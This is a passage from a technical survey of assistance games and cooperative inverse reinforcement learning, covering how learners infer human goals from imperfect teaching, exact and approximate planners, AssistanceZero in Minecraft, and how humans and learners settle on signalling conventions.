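Yuan and colleagues then tested the method with human teachers. Each participant saw one of five small maps with good, bad and neutral squares, along with the learner's current idea of the rewards. In each round, ten randomly chosen squares showed arrows for the direction the learner should take, and the participant picked the arrow that would help the learner most. Everyone taught both an ordinary and a teacher-aware learner. On all five maps, the teacher-aware learner got significantly closer to the true rewards and earned more reward, though it did less well with people than with the teaching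 program it was designed for.

The teachers had an easier task in this test than they would have helping in a kitchen. They could see what the learner believed, they chose from a short list of options, and they only had to teach. The results show that people choose helpfully enough under these conditions for a fairly crude model of teaching to be useful.

When a program picked the arrows at random, awareness did not help. Yuan and colleagues think the learner read too much into the random choices. They also simulated a teacher who always picked the least helpful example. A learner that knew this, and so used a negative β, still learned effectively, while an ordinary learner barely improved.

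## The best strategies when the human makes mistakes

Even when a learner knows how its teacher errs, working out how to respond is difficult because the teacher's behaviour depends on the learner's plan. If the learner changes how it will respond to tomatoes, a teacher who foresees the change may stop picking them, and the new plan may no longer suit her behaviour.

### Planning without listing her strategies

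The coordinator that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used to solve the game must choose among |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| combinations at every step, and the solution assumes that the human never errs. Malik and colleagues removed both limitations by using the fact that the human knows the state and the goal.

Their planner starts with the last round and works backwards. A plan σ for the learner consists of an action a_R to take now and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each action a_H that the human might take. By the time the planner evaluates σ, it has already evaluated the follow-up plans, so it can calculate what each of her actions is worth under each goal:

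Q_H(a_H) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × α(s′; θ)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and α(s′; θ) is the value of continuing from s′ with the follow-up plan v(a_H) if the goal is θ. A rational human takes the action with the highest Q_H, so the value of the whole plan is

α_σ(s; θ) = R(s; θ) + γ × max over a_H of Q_H(a_H).

This is the modified Bellman update. If the human makes mistakes, the planner replaces the maximum with an average over everything she might do:

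α_σ(s; θ) = R(s; θ) + γ × Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) × Q_H(a_H)

Here π_H is the human's error model, which gives the probability that she takes each action based on the values of all her actions. The Boltzmann formula is one example.

Neither update uses the learner's belief. A plan fixes the learner's response to each action, so the planner can calculate the plan's value under each goal separately. The planner uses the belief only at the end, to pick the plan with the highest average value across the goals.

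Malik and colleagues prove that the update for a rational human always finds an optimal policy pair. For any given plan, the best decision rule picks the best action for each goal, which is what the maximum does. The planner therefore only has to choose among the learner's |A_R| actions, so in the kitchen it has 4 options at each step instead of 64.

Suppose the kitchen game lasts two rounds. The learner plans to prepare meat first, then tomatoes if the human picked tomatoes and bread if she did anything else. The table gives the value of her first move if she makes no mistakes.

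| Her first move | Learner's second move | Value if she wants soup | Value if she wants a sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | Bread | 0 | 0 |

A rational human always gets her dish. If she instead makes Boltzmann errors with β = 3, she completes the dish in the second round 87% of the time, because only one of her four moves does so. A good first move is therefore worth 0.87 instead of 1, so she makes one 82% of the time if she wants soup and 93% of the time if she wants a sandwich. Overall, the plan produces the right dish 71% of the time for soup and 81% for a sandwich, or 76% on average.

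This kitchen is so simple that a learner that ignored the human's actions would do just as well. If it always made meat and then bread, she could add whatever else either dish needed. But she would have to know the learner's plan in advance, and the method assumes throughout that she does.

The method also assumes that the learner knows the human's error model. That model can take many forms, as long as her choices depend on Q_H, whose values already account for her future mistakes. The method doesn't cover a human who misjudges those values, such as a cook who underestimates how long soup takes.

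### What the planner found in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues timed the standard and modified planners on kitchens with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

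Extra ingredients were harder to handle than extra recipes. With three ingredients, the standard planner hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The difficulty makes sense because a plan needs a follow-up for every action the human might take, so the number of plans still grows very quickly with the number of ingredients.

For larger kitchens, they put the same update into two approximate planners. The first uses only a sample of the learner's possible beliefs. After an hour on a kitchen with five ingredients, its standard version had found nothing better than a value of 0. The modified version reached the maximum value, 0.9025, with five, six and seven ingredients. When they increased the number of recipes to four instead, the modified version reached 0.679 and the standard one 0.451. The standard version's value is half the maximum, which suggests that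 it could make only two of the four dishes. The second planner estimates values by simulating many games. With four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the modified version averaged 0.63 and the standard one 0.43, though both results varied a lot between runs.

These calculations produced the teaching described earlier, in which the human picks tomatoes if the goal is soup and waits if it is a sandwich, without any reward for teaching. In kitchens with three ingredients, the optimal pair made the right dish every time, while a human who cooked as if alone, paired with a learner that used IRL, failed up to half the time.

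They then tested simulated humans who make mistakes, using three ingredients and four recipes. The human either taught the learner or cooked as if alone, and either made no mistakes or made Boltzmann errors. The learner planned for one of these four kinds of human, which was not always the kind it was playing with. The table gives the share of games that ended with the right dish.

| Human | Learner expects teaching, no errors | Learner expects teaching with errors | Learner expects a lone cook, no errors | Learner expects a lone cook with errors |
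|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, never errs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, errs | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Cooks as if alone, never errs | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Cooks as if alone, errs | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour affected the results much more than the learner's model of it. When the human taught and made errors, a learner that expected a cook who worked alone and made no errors did as well as one with the correct model. Small differences in the table probably mean little. For example, when the human did work alone without errors, the learner that expected this succeeded 70% of the time, four percentage points less than one that wrongly expected teaching, although the correct model should never do worse on average.

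A follow-up with ten kinds of human had similar results. Some of these humans chose 1% or 10% of their moves at random, and half had a bias towards waiting, which Malik and colleagues created by giving them a reward of 0.25 each time they waited. That bias is at least a systematic error, which the Boltzmann formula alone wouldn't produce.

They also ran a pilot study with twelve people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant cooked with two virtual robots, one planned with CIRL and one with IRL, in games with two to five recipes. Overall, the CIRL robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08), and it did clearly better only with five recipes. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the CIRL robot. However, the experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer", so the study didn't test whether people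 teach without prompting. Even so, many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One said she always tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

### Slips in the paperclips game

The paperclips game is small enough to work out by hand which strategies change when the human makes mistakes. The figures below are calculated from the game's payoffs, not taken from a paper. Suppose that with probability ε the human slips and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each, with equal probability.

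Mistakes don't change which choice the human should intend. If she intends a choice worth X in total, her expected total is (1 − ε)X plus ε times the average of the three totals. The second term is the same whatever she intends, so the choice with the largest X is still best. She should still aim for the mixed pair only when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

The learner's strategy also stays the same, at least until slips become very common. After seeing two staples, the learner's expected value of θ is about 0.22 without slips and about 0.24 with ε = 0.1. Both are far below 4/9, the point at which it should switch from ninety staples to the mixed batch. The expected value reaches 4/9 only when ε is about 0.84. If she slips more often than that, the learner should ignore what she makes and produce fifty of each. Teaching then has no purpose, so she should aim for whichever two items are worth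 most.

Below that point, the expected total is

(1 − ε) × 69.27 + ε × 47.67,

where 47.67 is the average when she acts at random and the learner believes her. With ε = 0.1 the total is about 67.1. The slips lose about 2.2, eight times what deliberate teaching added to this game. The learner can't recover any of it by knowing the error rate, because its best response is the same as if she never slipped. About a quarter of the mixed pairs it sees are slips, but it has no way to tell which.

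Boltzmann errors do much less damage than uniform errors because they happen mostly when two choices are nearly equal. Suppose the human chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.5, applied to the totals that her choices lead to. The next table compares her with a human who makes the wrong choice just as often but slips uniformly.

| Type of error | How often she makes the wrong choice | Expected total |
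|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69.27 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 5.9% | 69.14 |
| Uniform slips, ε = 0.089 | 5.9% | 67.36 |

The uniform slips cause a loss about fourteen times as large. A designer therefore cannot tell from the error rate alone how much a teacher's mistakes will matter.

The Boltzmann human is so careful partly because she foresees what the learner will do. In the earlier example with θ = 0.2, making the mixed pair by mistake lowers the total by 22.6, so she does it only about once in 80,000 times. If she considered only the worth of her own items, with the same β, she would choose the two staples 44% of the time. A learner that assumes she accounts for its later actions could therefore badly misjudge how often she errs.

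### Choosing what she responds to

The learner's policy also affects how much the human's behaviour reveals. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study a learner that announces its policy at the start of each episode. The human then chooses hers, so from her point of view the learner has designed the environment she acts in.

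In the main example, the human and the learner move a cart around a seven-by-seven grid to collect three rewards, and only the human knows where the rewards are. She chooses the direction, and the learner decides which two of the four doors in each cell to unlock. If the open doors lead to only one corner, she will go there for almost any reward in it, but if they lead to a fork, her choice shows which side she prefers.

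A learner with enough control over the environment could, in principle, learn everything it needs from one episode. Suppose the human has two actions in every state. The first sends her to a state chosen uniformly at random. The second shifts those probabilities slightly, by amounts that the learner chooses. If she always takes the first action, then none of the shifts would have raised her expected reward. The learner can choose the shifts so that they sum to zero across all states but one. If one of these shifts lowered her expected reward, another would have to raise it, so none of them changes it. Each therefore gives an exact equation about the rewards. Enough of these equations determine the reward function up to its scale, its sign and an added constant, and the shift in the remaining state settles the sign.

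This result is striking because IRL in a fixed environment usually leaves many reward functions possible. But the learner has to know the reward function already to choose the right shifts, so it can only use them to test a guess. The proof also assumes a human who makes no mistakes. In all states but one, she is indifferent between her two actions, so the proof works only if she happens to break the ties the right way. Few learners could control an environment this closely.

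Kleine Büning and colleagues use Bayes' rule to estimate the reward function and β together from the paths taken by a human who makes mistakes. In simulations with β = 10, the learner learned much more from paths in new environments than from the same number of paths in one environment. Their learner always plays the policy that looks best under its current estimate, and the environment varies because that estimate keeps changing. They describe this as intelligent probing, although the learner never chooses a policy in order to learn. A learner that deliberately looked for situations where the human's choice would be informative might do better still.

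They also found that the best policy to announce to an erring human can be a strange one. Suppose she can cook a meal worth 3 by herself, or hand over to a learner that can make a snack worth 1 or do nothing. Once she has handed over, the learner should obviously make the snack. But if β = 1 and she knows the snack is on offer, she hands over 12% of the time. If the learner announces that it will do nothing, she hands over only 5% of the time, and the expected reward rises from 2.76 to 2.86. (The numbers are illustrative, but the example has the same structure as the one in their proof.)

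No policy is best in every state here, because the best announcement includes a move that the learner would regret having to make. Even uniform slips can cause this problem. In one example, the human plans as though she will never slip, so she heads for a prize that she often misses.

This is a difficulty for any planner that works backwards, including the one from Malik and colleagues. To save time, their planner discards any plan that is never better than some other plan, so it would drop "do nothing" right after evaluating the last round. Discarding such plans is harmless when the human is rational, which is the only case their optimality proof covers. When the human makes mistakes, the planner may miss the best plan the learner could announce, but it still finds one that the learner would be willing to carry out.

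Kleine Büning and colleagues used approximate planners that don't account for the same problem. These planners still earned more reward than a learner following its half of the optimal policy pair, and their advantage was largest when the human made the most mistakes. With β = 20, the two approaches did almost equally well.

### From six recipes to 10^400 houses

Exact planning probably can't scale to large problems. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that a human and a learner play many times, with a goal that may change each round. Unlike in CIRL, the learner sees the reward. They prove that efficient algorithms can earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks toward zero as the game continues. No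 efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

The 63% guarantee comes from diminishing returns. A strategy for the learner assigns one response to each human action, and for each goal the human then picks the action that gets the most useful response. Adding another response helps less if the existing ones already serve most goals well. In many problems of this kind, 63% is the most that an efficient algorithm can guarantee. But the guarantee requires the human to run an algorithm that changes her strategy rarely enough for the learner to keep up. It therefore applies more naturally to two programs than to a person and a program.

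A learner can do well in practice even without guarantees. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a player build a house out of blocks in the video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the blueprint. There are about 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant can choose from more than 20,000 actions. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

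They first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing. Their best version rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a training signal for placing correct blocks, but the assistant still built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero instead separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Its network uses the history of the game to predict which action the assistant should take, how much reward will follow, which block belongs in each position, and what the human will do next.

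To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations. In each one, it picks a promising action for the assistant, samples a human action from the network's prediction, and estimates the reward from the predicted blocks. Predicting the block at each position separately avoids listing 10^400 possible houses and is enough to calculate the expected reward for placing a block. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to match the moves the search preferred, the rewards that followed, the true blueprint, and the simulated human's actual moves.

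The human in these simulations follows a fixed policy, whereas the human in Malik and colleagues' method works out the assistant's plan and responds to it. AssistanceZero therefore looks for a best response to one model of a person, and the quality of that model matters a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human, and the table shows four. The prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of real people playing with an assistant, so lower is better.

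| Human model | Prediction error | Share of house built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward with PPO, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.24 | 99% |
| Trained for reward with AlphaZero | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitates recorded players and plans ahead | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The roughly Boltzmann-rational model predicted people's actions very poorly. If the errors were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, it did worse than guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions, which would give an error of 9.9. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors built up and it fell behind real players. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the model that combines imitation with planning. They had trained it on only 18 games by five people, and half of those games were played with an expert human assistant.

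They compared the resulting assistant with two others. One predicted the human's next action without seeing the blueprint and took that action when it was confident, much like autocomplete. The other started from the same network and learned to imitate the expert human assistant. All three played with the chosen human model.

| Assistant | Human actions per house | Share of house built by the assistant |
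|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

With AssistanceZero, the human took over a quarter fewer actions, and the pair built slightly more of the house. Its lead over the assistant trained by imitation is less impressive because that assistant had only a handful of expert games to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation against the true blueprints. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare it with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game.

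Finally, sixteen people each built one house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and a participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. No one had programmed it to do this. It had learned to use the information about the blueprint that a human reveals by removing a block.

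This is the best evidence so far that the approach can help real people when there are many possible goals. But the participants had an exact blueprint to follow, so the study tested people who build imperfectly, not people who are unsure what they want.

*AssistanceZero* ends by proposing to train language models in the same way, with chat messages as actions and a language model playing the human. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training close to this. A simulated user with a hidden goal talks to the assistant for up to five turns, and language models with access to that goal then score the conversation. Assistants that act without waiting for a request must also decide when to act. In a block-building task from *MindZero* (2026), a helper that waits until it is sure of the goal has little left to do, while one that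 commits too early can lose a lot by building the wrong thing.

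## Several equilibria, and how the two sides reach a good one

Each optimal plan described so far works only if both players follow it. Because the human and the learner share a reward, neither has a reason to mislead the other, but when several plans are equally good, they still need some other way to settle on the same one.

Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with two buttons. A human wants either a blue or a red object, and presses a blue or a red button to show the learner which one to pick up. Matching the colours is the obvious convention, but swapping them works equally well. If she expects the learner to take the blue button as a request for the red object, she should press blue when she wants red, and the learner should then pick up the red object.

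Suppose she is equally likely to want either object, and the right one is worth 1. The table gives the average reward for several pairs of strategies.

| | Learner matches colours | Learner crosses colours | Learner always picks up red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human matches colours | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Human crosses colours | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Human always presses blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If one player matches the colours and the other crosses them, they fail every time, even though either convention would work if both players used it. They would do better if the learner ignored the buttons.

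Both perfect conventions are equilibria, but so is the pair in the bottom right corner. There, the teacher always presses the same button, so the learner can't infer anything from it and may as well always pick up red. Since the learner ignores the buttons, she gains nothing by pressing a different one. So although an optimal policy pair is always an equilibrium, the players can also get stuck in an equilibrium that earns half the reward they could get if they changed together.

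If the teacher were equally likely to want red or blue, the two could easily escape the bad equilibrium. Once she favoured the matching button even slightly, the learner would do better by picking up the colour of the button she pressed. But if she wants red 80% of the time, the learner should pick up blue after a blue press only if she is more than four times as likely to press blue when she wants blue as when she wants red. Weaker hints don't change what the learner does, so she has no incentive to give them.

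The number of perfect conventions also grows quickly, reaching 3,628,800 with ten objects and ten buttons. If each player picked one at random, they would get one object in ten right on average, which is no better than guessing. The kitchen game has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale, since the human can signal a sandwich by preparing bread or by waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that computing an optimal policy pair does not solve the game for a real machine, because the other player's strategy is unknown to it. They left the choice between several optimal pairs to later work.

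### Following a convention or teaching one

The learner can coordinate with people by adopting whatever convention they already use. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer, 2018) treats a group's conventions, such as its rules for navigating in traffic, as its choice of equilibrium. Programs trained with one another by reinforcement learning tend to find a convention that earns high reward in training, but a program that then joins the group will fail if the group uses a different convention.

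Lerer gave the program a few samples of the group's behaviour and trained it partly to imitate them. In simulations of traffic, communication and team coordination, this made the program much more likely to learn a strategy that fitted the group's convention. A few samples may be enough because they only have to show which equilibrium the group is in, and the program can learn the rest of the strategy by reinforcement learning. In the button game, one press is enough to identify the convention if the learner also finds out which object she wanted.

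The learner can also choose the convention and teach it to the human. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, consider a person who uses a joystick to show a robot arm whether she wants a notepad or the marker beside it. Most people would push the joystick straight towards the notepad to choose it, but a small error would then point the joystick at the marker. Pushing up for the notepad and down for the marker takes no more effort and is much clearer. Jonnavittula and Losey treat these conventions as different solutions of one CIRL game, in which the human knows the goal and the robot knows the convention.

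Their robot teaches by moving. It works out which object she most likely wants, then looks for the movement that would have increased its confidence the most if she had made it with the joystick. The movement also has to help with the task. If V is the most reward the robot could earn by completing the task on its own, and Q is what it could earn after making this movement first, the robot requires

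V − Q ≤ ε.

The arm always makes the most helpful movement when ε = 0, and accepts some delay to demonstrate the convention when ε is larger. For example, it swings upwards on its way to the notepad, and the person may push up next time.

Jonnavittula and Losey compare the robot's demonstrations with leaving people to work out the convention themselves. They model the human as choosing among a fixed number of joystick directions, one of which is right. If she finds it by trial and error, her expected number of wrong inputs grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts. They prove that she does better by copying the robot. In their user study, people who received the demonstrations spent less time controlling the arm than people who had to discover the convention alone, and the demonstrations also worked better than written instructions.

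However, the robot has to guess what she wants before it can demonstrate anything, and it bases that guess on the convention she hasn't learned yet. If she pushes down to ask for the notepad, it will conclude that she wants the marker and teach her the signal for the marker.

### The ceiling on a literal learner's belief

People often coordinate without one teaching the other. Two friends who have agreed to meet but haven't set a time might both pick noon because it stands out. Thomas Schelling called such solutions focal points, and Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots will need to take them into account. Lazarski and Fisac use the literal human, who simply pursues her goal, as the focal point, because both players can work out how she would behave and reason from there.

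Their method uses four levels of the recursion from the park example. In each round the human acts first, and the learner sees her action before responding.

| Level | Player | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Literal human | pursues the goal as if alone, with Boltzmann errors |
| 1 | Literal learner | assumes she is literal, and responds with Boltzmann errors of its own |
| 2 | Pedagogic human | chooses by the Boltzmann formula, according to the reward she expects once a literal learner has responded |
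| 3 | Pragmatic learner | assumes she is pedagogic, and takes the response with the highest expected reward |

Engineers would build the pragmatic learner, which simulates the other three. To keep the calculation short, every player that looks ahead assumes that the learner will know the goal for certain after this round. This assumption is usually too optimistic, but Lazarski and Fisac look for games in which it is true.

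They begin with a weakness of the literal learner. In the kitchen, its belief in the sandwich after seeing bread never rose above 60%, even if the human made no errors. More generally, suppose there are two goals. One has k best actions for a human working alone. All of these are also among the m best actions for the other goal. If the learner starts with belief b in the first goal and sees one of the k actions, its belief rises to at most

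m b / (m b + k(1 − b)).

For bread, k = 2, m = 3 and b = 1/2, which gives 60%. With more than two goals, each goal for which the action is a best action gets a weight equal to its prior probability divided by its number of best actions. The learner's belief in a goal can be at most that goal's share of the total weight, which is below 100% whenever the action is also a best action for another goal.

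The ceiling can make a mistake impossible to correct. In Lazarski and Fisac's example, a human and a robot build a shape from four blocks. The human puts down the first block and the robot puts one on top of it, which is correct for both shapes she might want. Each then places one more block. The wide shape needs both of these blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1.

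| The last two blocks | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the side | 2 | 0 |
| One at the side, one on top | 0 | 2 |
| Both on top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the robot's initial belief in the wide shape. A literal human who wants the wide shape places her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she could do either job first, so she places it at the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, a literal learner therefore has a belief in the wide shape of at most

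b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

The robot should add a second block at the side only if this is above one half, which requires b to be above 1/3. With a lower b, it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. So a human who wants the wide shape can't get it, whatever she does. Making the robot assume that she errs less often doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that she never errs.

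The literal human and the literal learner are also in equilibrium here when b is below 1/3. The learner's response is then the best one to a literal human, and the human can't do better by changing her behaviour, because the learner will build the tall shape regardless. With b = 0.2 they earn 1.6 on average, although a different pair of strategies would earn 2. As with the buttons that nobody uses, the players are stuck in a worse equilibrium, but here they reach it by each doing what seems sensible.

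### One round of reasoning

Reasoning about a literal learner that never made errors wouldn't get the players out of this trap. A pedagogic human would see that both of her actions lead to the same shape, so she would have no reason to prefer either. Lazarski and Fisac therefore have her imagine a literal learner that sometimes errs.

Suppose b = 0.2 and this imagined learner has a β of 1. If she places her block at the side, its belief in the wide shape rises to 1/3, and it places the next block at the side 34% of the time. If she places her block on top, it places the next one at the side 88% of the time. These are the values of her two actions.

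| Her placement | Value if she wants the wide shape | Value if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She now strictly prefers one placement under each goal. If she makes no errors, she places the block at the side when she wants the wide shape and on top when she wants the tall one. The pragmatic learner works this out, so when it sees a block at the side, it becomes certain that she wants the wide shape, even though it had thought this unlikely. It adds the second block at the side and the pair earns 2. A lone builder could begin the tall shape equally well with either placement, but now only a block on top signals that shape.

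Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable, at a given state and belief, if it meets two conditions. First, none of the pedagogic human's best actions for one goal is also a best action for another. Second, after any of these actions, the human and the learner can still earn as much as they would have if the learner had known the goal from the start. The block game meets both conditions. The paperclips game fails the second, because the human gives up some of the value of her own two items when she makes the mixed pair to teach the learner.

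They prove that in an action-separable game, the pedagogic human and the pragmatic learner form an optimal policy pair if neither makes errors. Whatever her goal, the human takes an action that is best for that goal and no other, so the learner becomes certain of the goal. Signaling this way loses no reward, so the pair can earn as much as a fully informed pair would. No pair of strategies can earn more under any goal, so theirs is optimal, and an optimal pair is always an equilibrium. Further levels of reasoning could not increase their reward.

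The proof leads to an algorithm for the learner, which Lazarski and Fisac call Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response:

1. For each goal, find the best actions of a literal human.
2. For each human action, work out what a literal learner would believe after seeing it and how likely it would be to make each response, with some errors.
3. For each goal, find the actions that would earn a pedagogic human the most, given those responses.
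4. If any action appears under two goals, or loses reward, stop. The method doesn't apply.
5. Otherwise, match each action to its goal. When the human takes one of these actions, respond as if the goal were known.

The running time is proportional to the number of goals times each player's number of actions. A kitchen task with two dishes and four actions per player takes about 32 evaluations (2 × 4 × 4), whereas an exact planner has to consider how the learner's belief might change over many rounds.

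Many games don't allow this speed, because each goal needs at least one action of its own. A human with four actions can't signal ten dishes in one round. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work the games where one round only narrows down the goals.

The two buttons don't qualify either, even though they could signal the goal perfectly. Pressing either button does nothing for a literal human's task, so she has no reason to prefer one. The literal learner therefore learns nothing from her choice, the pedagogic human is indifferent too, and the algorithm stops at the fourth step. This kind of reasoning can select a convention only where the task already gives some actions a natural meaning. For arbitrary signals, the players still need matching colours, past experience or an explicit agreement.

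### How reliable the teacher has to be

The theorem covers a human who makes no errors. Suppose instead that she chooses between placements by the Boltzmann formula, still valuing them as in the table above, and that the pragmatic learner knows her β. The next table gives the results for b = 0.2, calculated from the paper's formulas, in which the imagined literal learner assumes she makes no errors.

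| Her β | Learner's belief in the wide shape after a block at the side | Success if she wants the wide shape | Success if she wants the tall shape | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 53% | 94% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 71% | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 10 | 95% | over 99% | 99% | 99% |
| No errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With β = 1, the pragmatic learner builds the tall shape whatever she does, as the literal learner would. It treats a block at the side as evidence for the wide shape, but this evidence is too weak to change its choice. She would also place a block there by mistake 39% of the time when she wanted the tall shape, and the tall shape was four times as likely to begin with. Her signal changes the outcome only when her β is above about 2.7.

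Just above that point, the main effect is to redistribute the failures. With β = 3, a human who wants the wide shape goes from never getting it to nearly always getting it, but one who wants the tall shape now fails to get it 21% of the time because of her own mistakes. Overall success rises by only two percentage points.

The requirement becomes much stricter when the learner starts more confident. If its belief in the wide shape is 1%, a case Lazarski and Fisac also examine, her β must be about 270 before a block at the side changes the learner's mind. One placement hardly affects what the imagined literal learner would do, so under the tall shape her two options differ in value by only 0.017, and an ordinary human would choose between them almost at random.

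Imagining a more competent literal learner makes this worse. With b = 0.2, raising that learner's β from 1 to 5 raises the β she needs from 2.7 to about 20, because a literal learner that rarely errs will almost always build the tall shape and leave her little to gain from signalling. For b below 1/3, Lazarski and Fisac show that if the imagined learner's β grows, hers has to grow faster than exp(κβ), where β is the imagined learner's and

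κ = 2(1 − 3b)/(1 + b).

So the theorem's guarantee that she can correct the learner from any starting belief holds only in the limit. In one move, an imperfect teacher can correct a mild mistake but not a confident one. In a longer task she could repeat the signal, but here the learner's next block finishes the shape. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only by computing its results for this game, so we don't know how people would place the blocks. They also argue that a pragmatic learner remains easier to steer when its model of the human is wrong, a disputed claim that the next section discusses.

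### Learning a convention by repetition

Players who can't reason their way to the same convention might still find one by trial and error. This is possible in the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study. In each of the T rounds, the learner sees the human's action, responds, and then sees a reward between 0 and 1, so it can detect if it keeps picking up the wrong object.

To measure how well the pair does, they define assistance regret:

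α × (the most that any fixed pair of strategies could have earned over the T rounds) − (what the players earned).

The comparison is demanding because the best pair is chosen after every goal is known. The 63% guarantee means that with α = 1 − 1/e, this regret grows more slowly than T.

A simple case shows where the 63% comes from. Suppose the learner can prepare trays of ingredients, each suitable for several dishes, and the human has three buttons. The learner's strategy assigns one tray to each button, so the learner can use at most three trays. The best convention uses the three trays that together cover the most dishes. Choosing those trays is the maximum coverage problem from computer science.

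A fast way to choose the trays is to repeatedly add the one that serves the most dishes not yet served. Each addition closes at least a third of the remaining gap to the best possible choice. After three additions the gap is at most (2/3)³, or about 30%, so the trays serve at least 70% as many dishes as the best three would. With k buttons the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues obtain the same fraction with a more elaborate method that also handles actions that affect the reward.

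Efficient algorithms probably can't guarantee more than 63%. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k trays serve every dish from collections in which no k trays serve more than a threshold just above 63% of the dishes. If two efficient learning algorithms could guarantee a larger fraction than 63%, one could draw dishes at random, let the algorithms play for a while, and check whether any convention they tried served more dishes than the threshold. This test would never find such a convention where none existed, and it would have a fixed chance of finding one that did. Problems with a fast randomised test of this kind make up the class RP, so RP would equal NP.

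This limit applies to the hardest cases. When there are as many free signals as goals, as in the button game, a perfect convention is easy to write down, and the only difficulty is agreeing on it.

### Why one side should hold still

Agreement is difficult when both players adapt at the same speed. Suppose the human matches the colours and the learner crosses them. They fail, so both switch, and now she crosses them while the learner matches them. They can keep failing this way indefinitely, like two people trying to pass in a corridor. If one of them keeps to the same convention for a while, the other can adapt to it.

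Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the steady role to the human because she has more information. She knows the goal, so after each round she can work out what every other combination of actions would have earned, while the learner sees only the reward for the response it chose. The human runs an algorithm that uses all the goals so far to plan for both players, and she plays her half of the plan. The algorithm is designed to change its plan rarely. The learner runs a separate trial-and-error algorithm for each human action, so what it learns about the blue button doesn't interfere with what it learns about the red one. These algorithms can also adjust when the best response changes.

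The regret is then at most the sum of two losses, plus a negligible term. The first arises because the plan may be worse than the best pair of strategies, and it grows roughly as √T. The second arises because the learner has to find its half of the plan again after every change, and it grows roughly as √(T × number of changes). The plan changes about √T times, so the second loss grows roughly as √(T × √T) = T^(3/4).

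To reduce the loss from relearning, the players can agree on a codebook before the game. Whenever the human's plan changes, she alerts the learner with a prearranged random sequence of actions, then spells out the learner's new strategy in code. If each player has four actions and the game lasts a million rounds, the alert takes 20 actions and the strategy takes four. The alert is long so that she will almost never produce it by accident while cooking. The learner no longer has to rediscover the plan by trial and error, and total regret grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can improve on that rate, and it is not known whether players can achieve it without a codebook.

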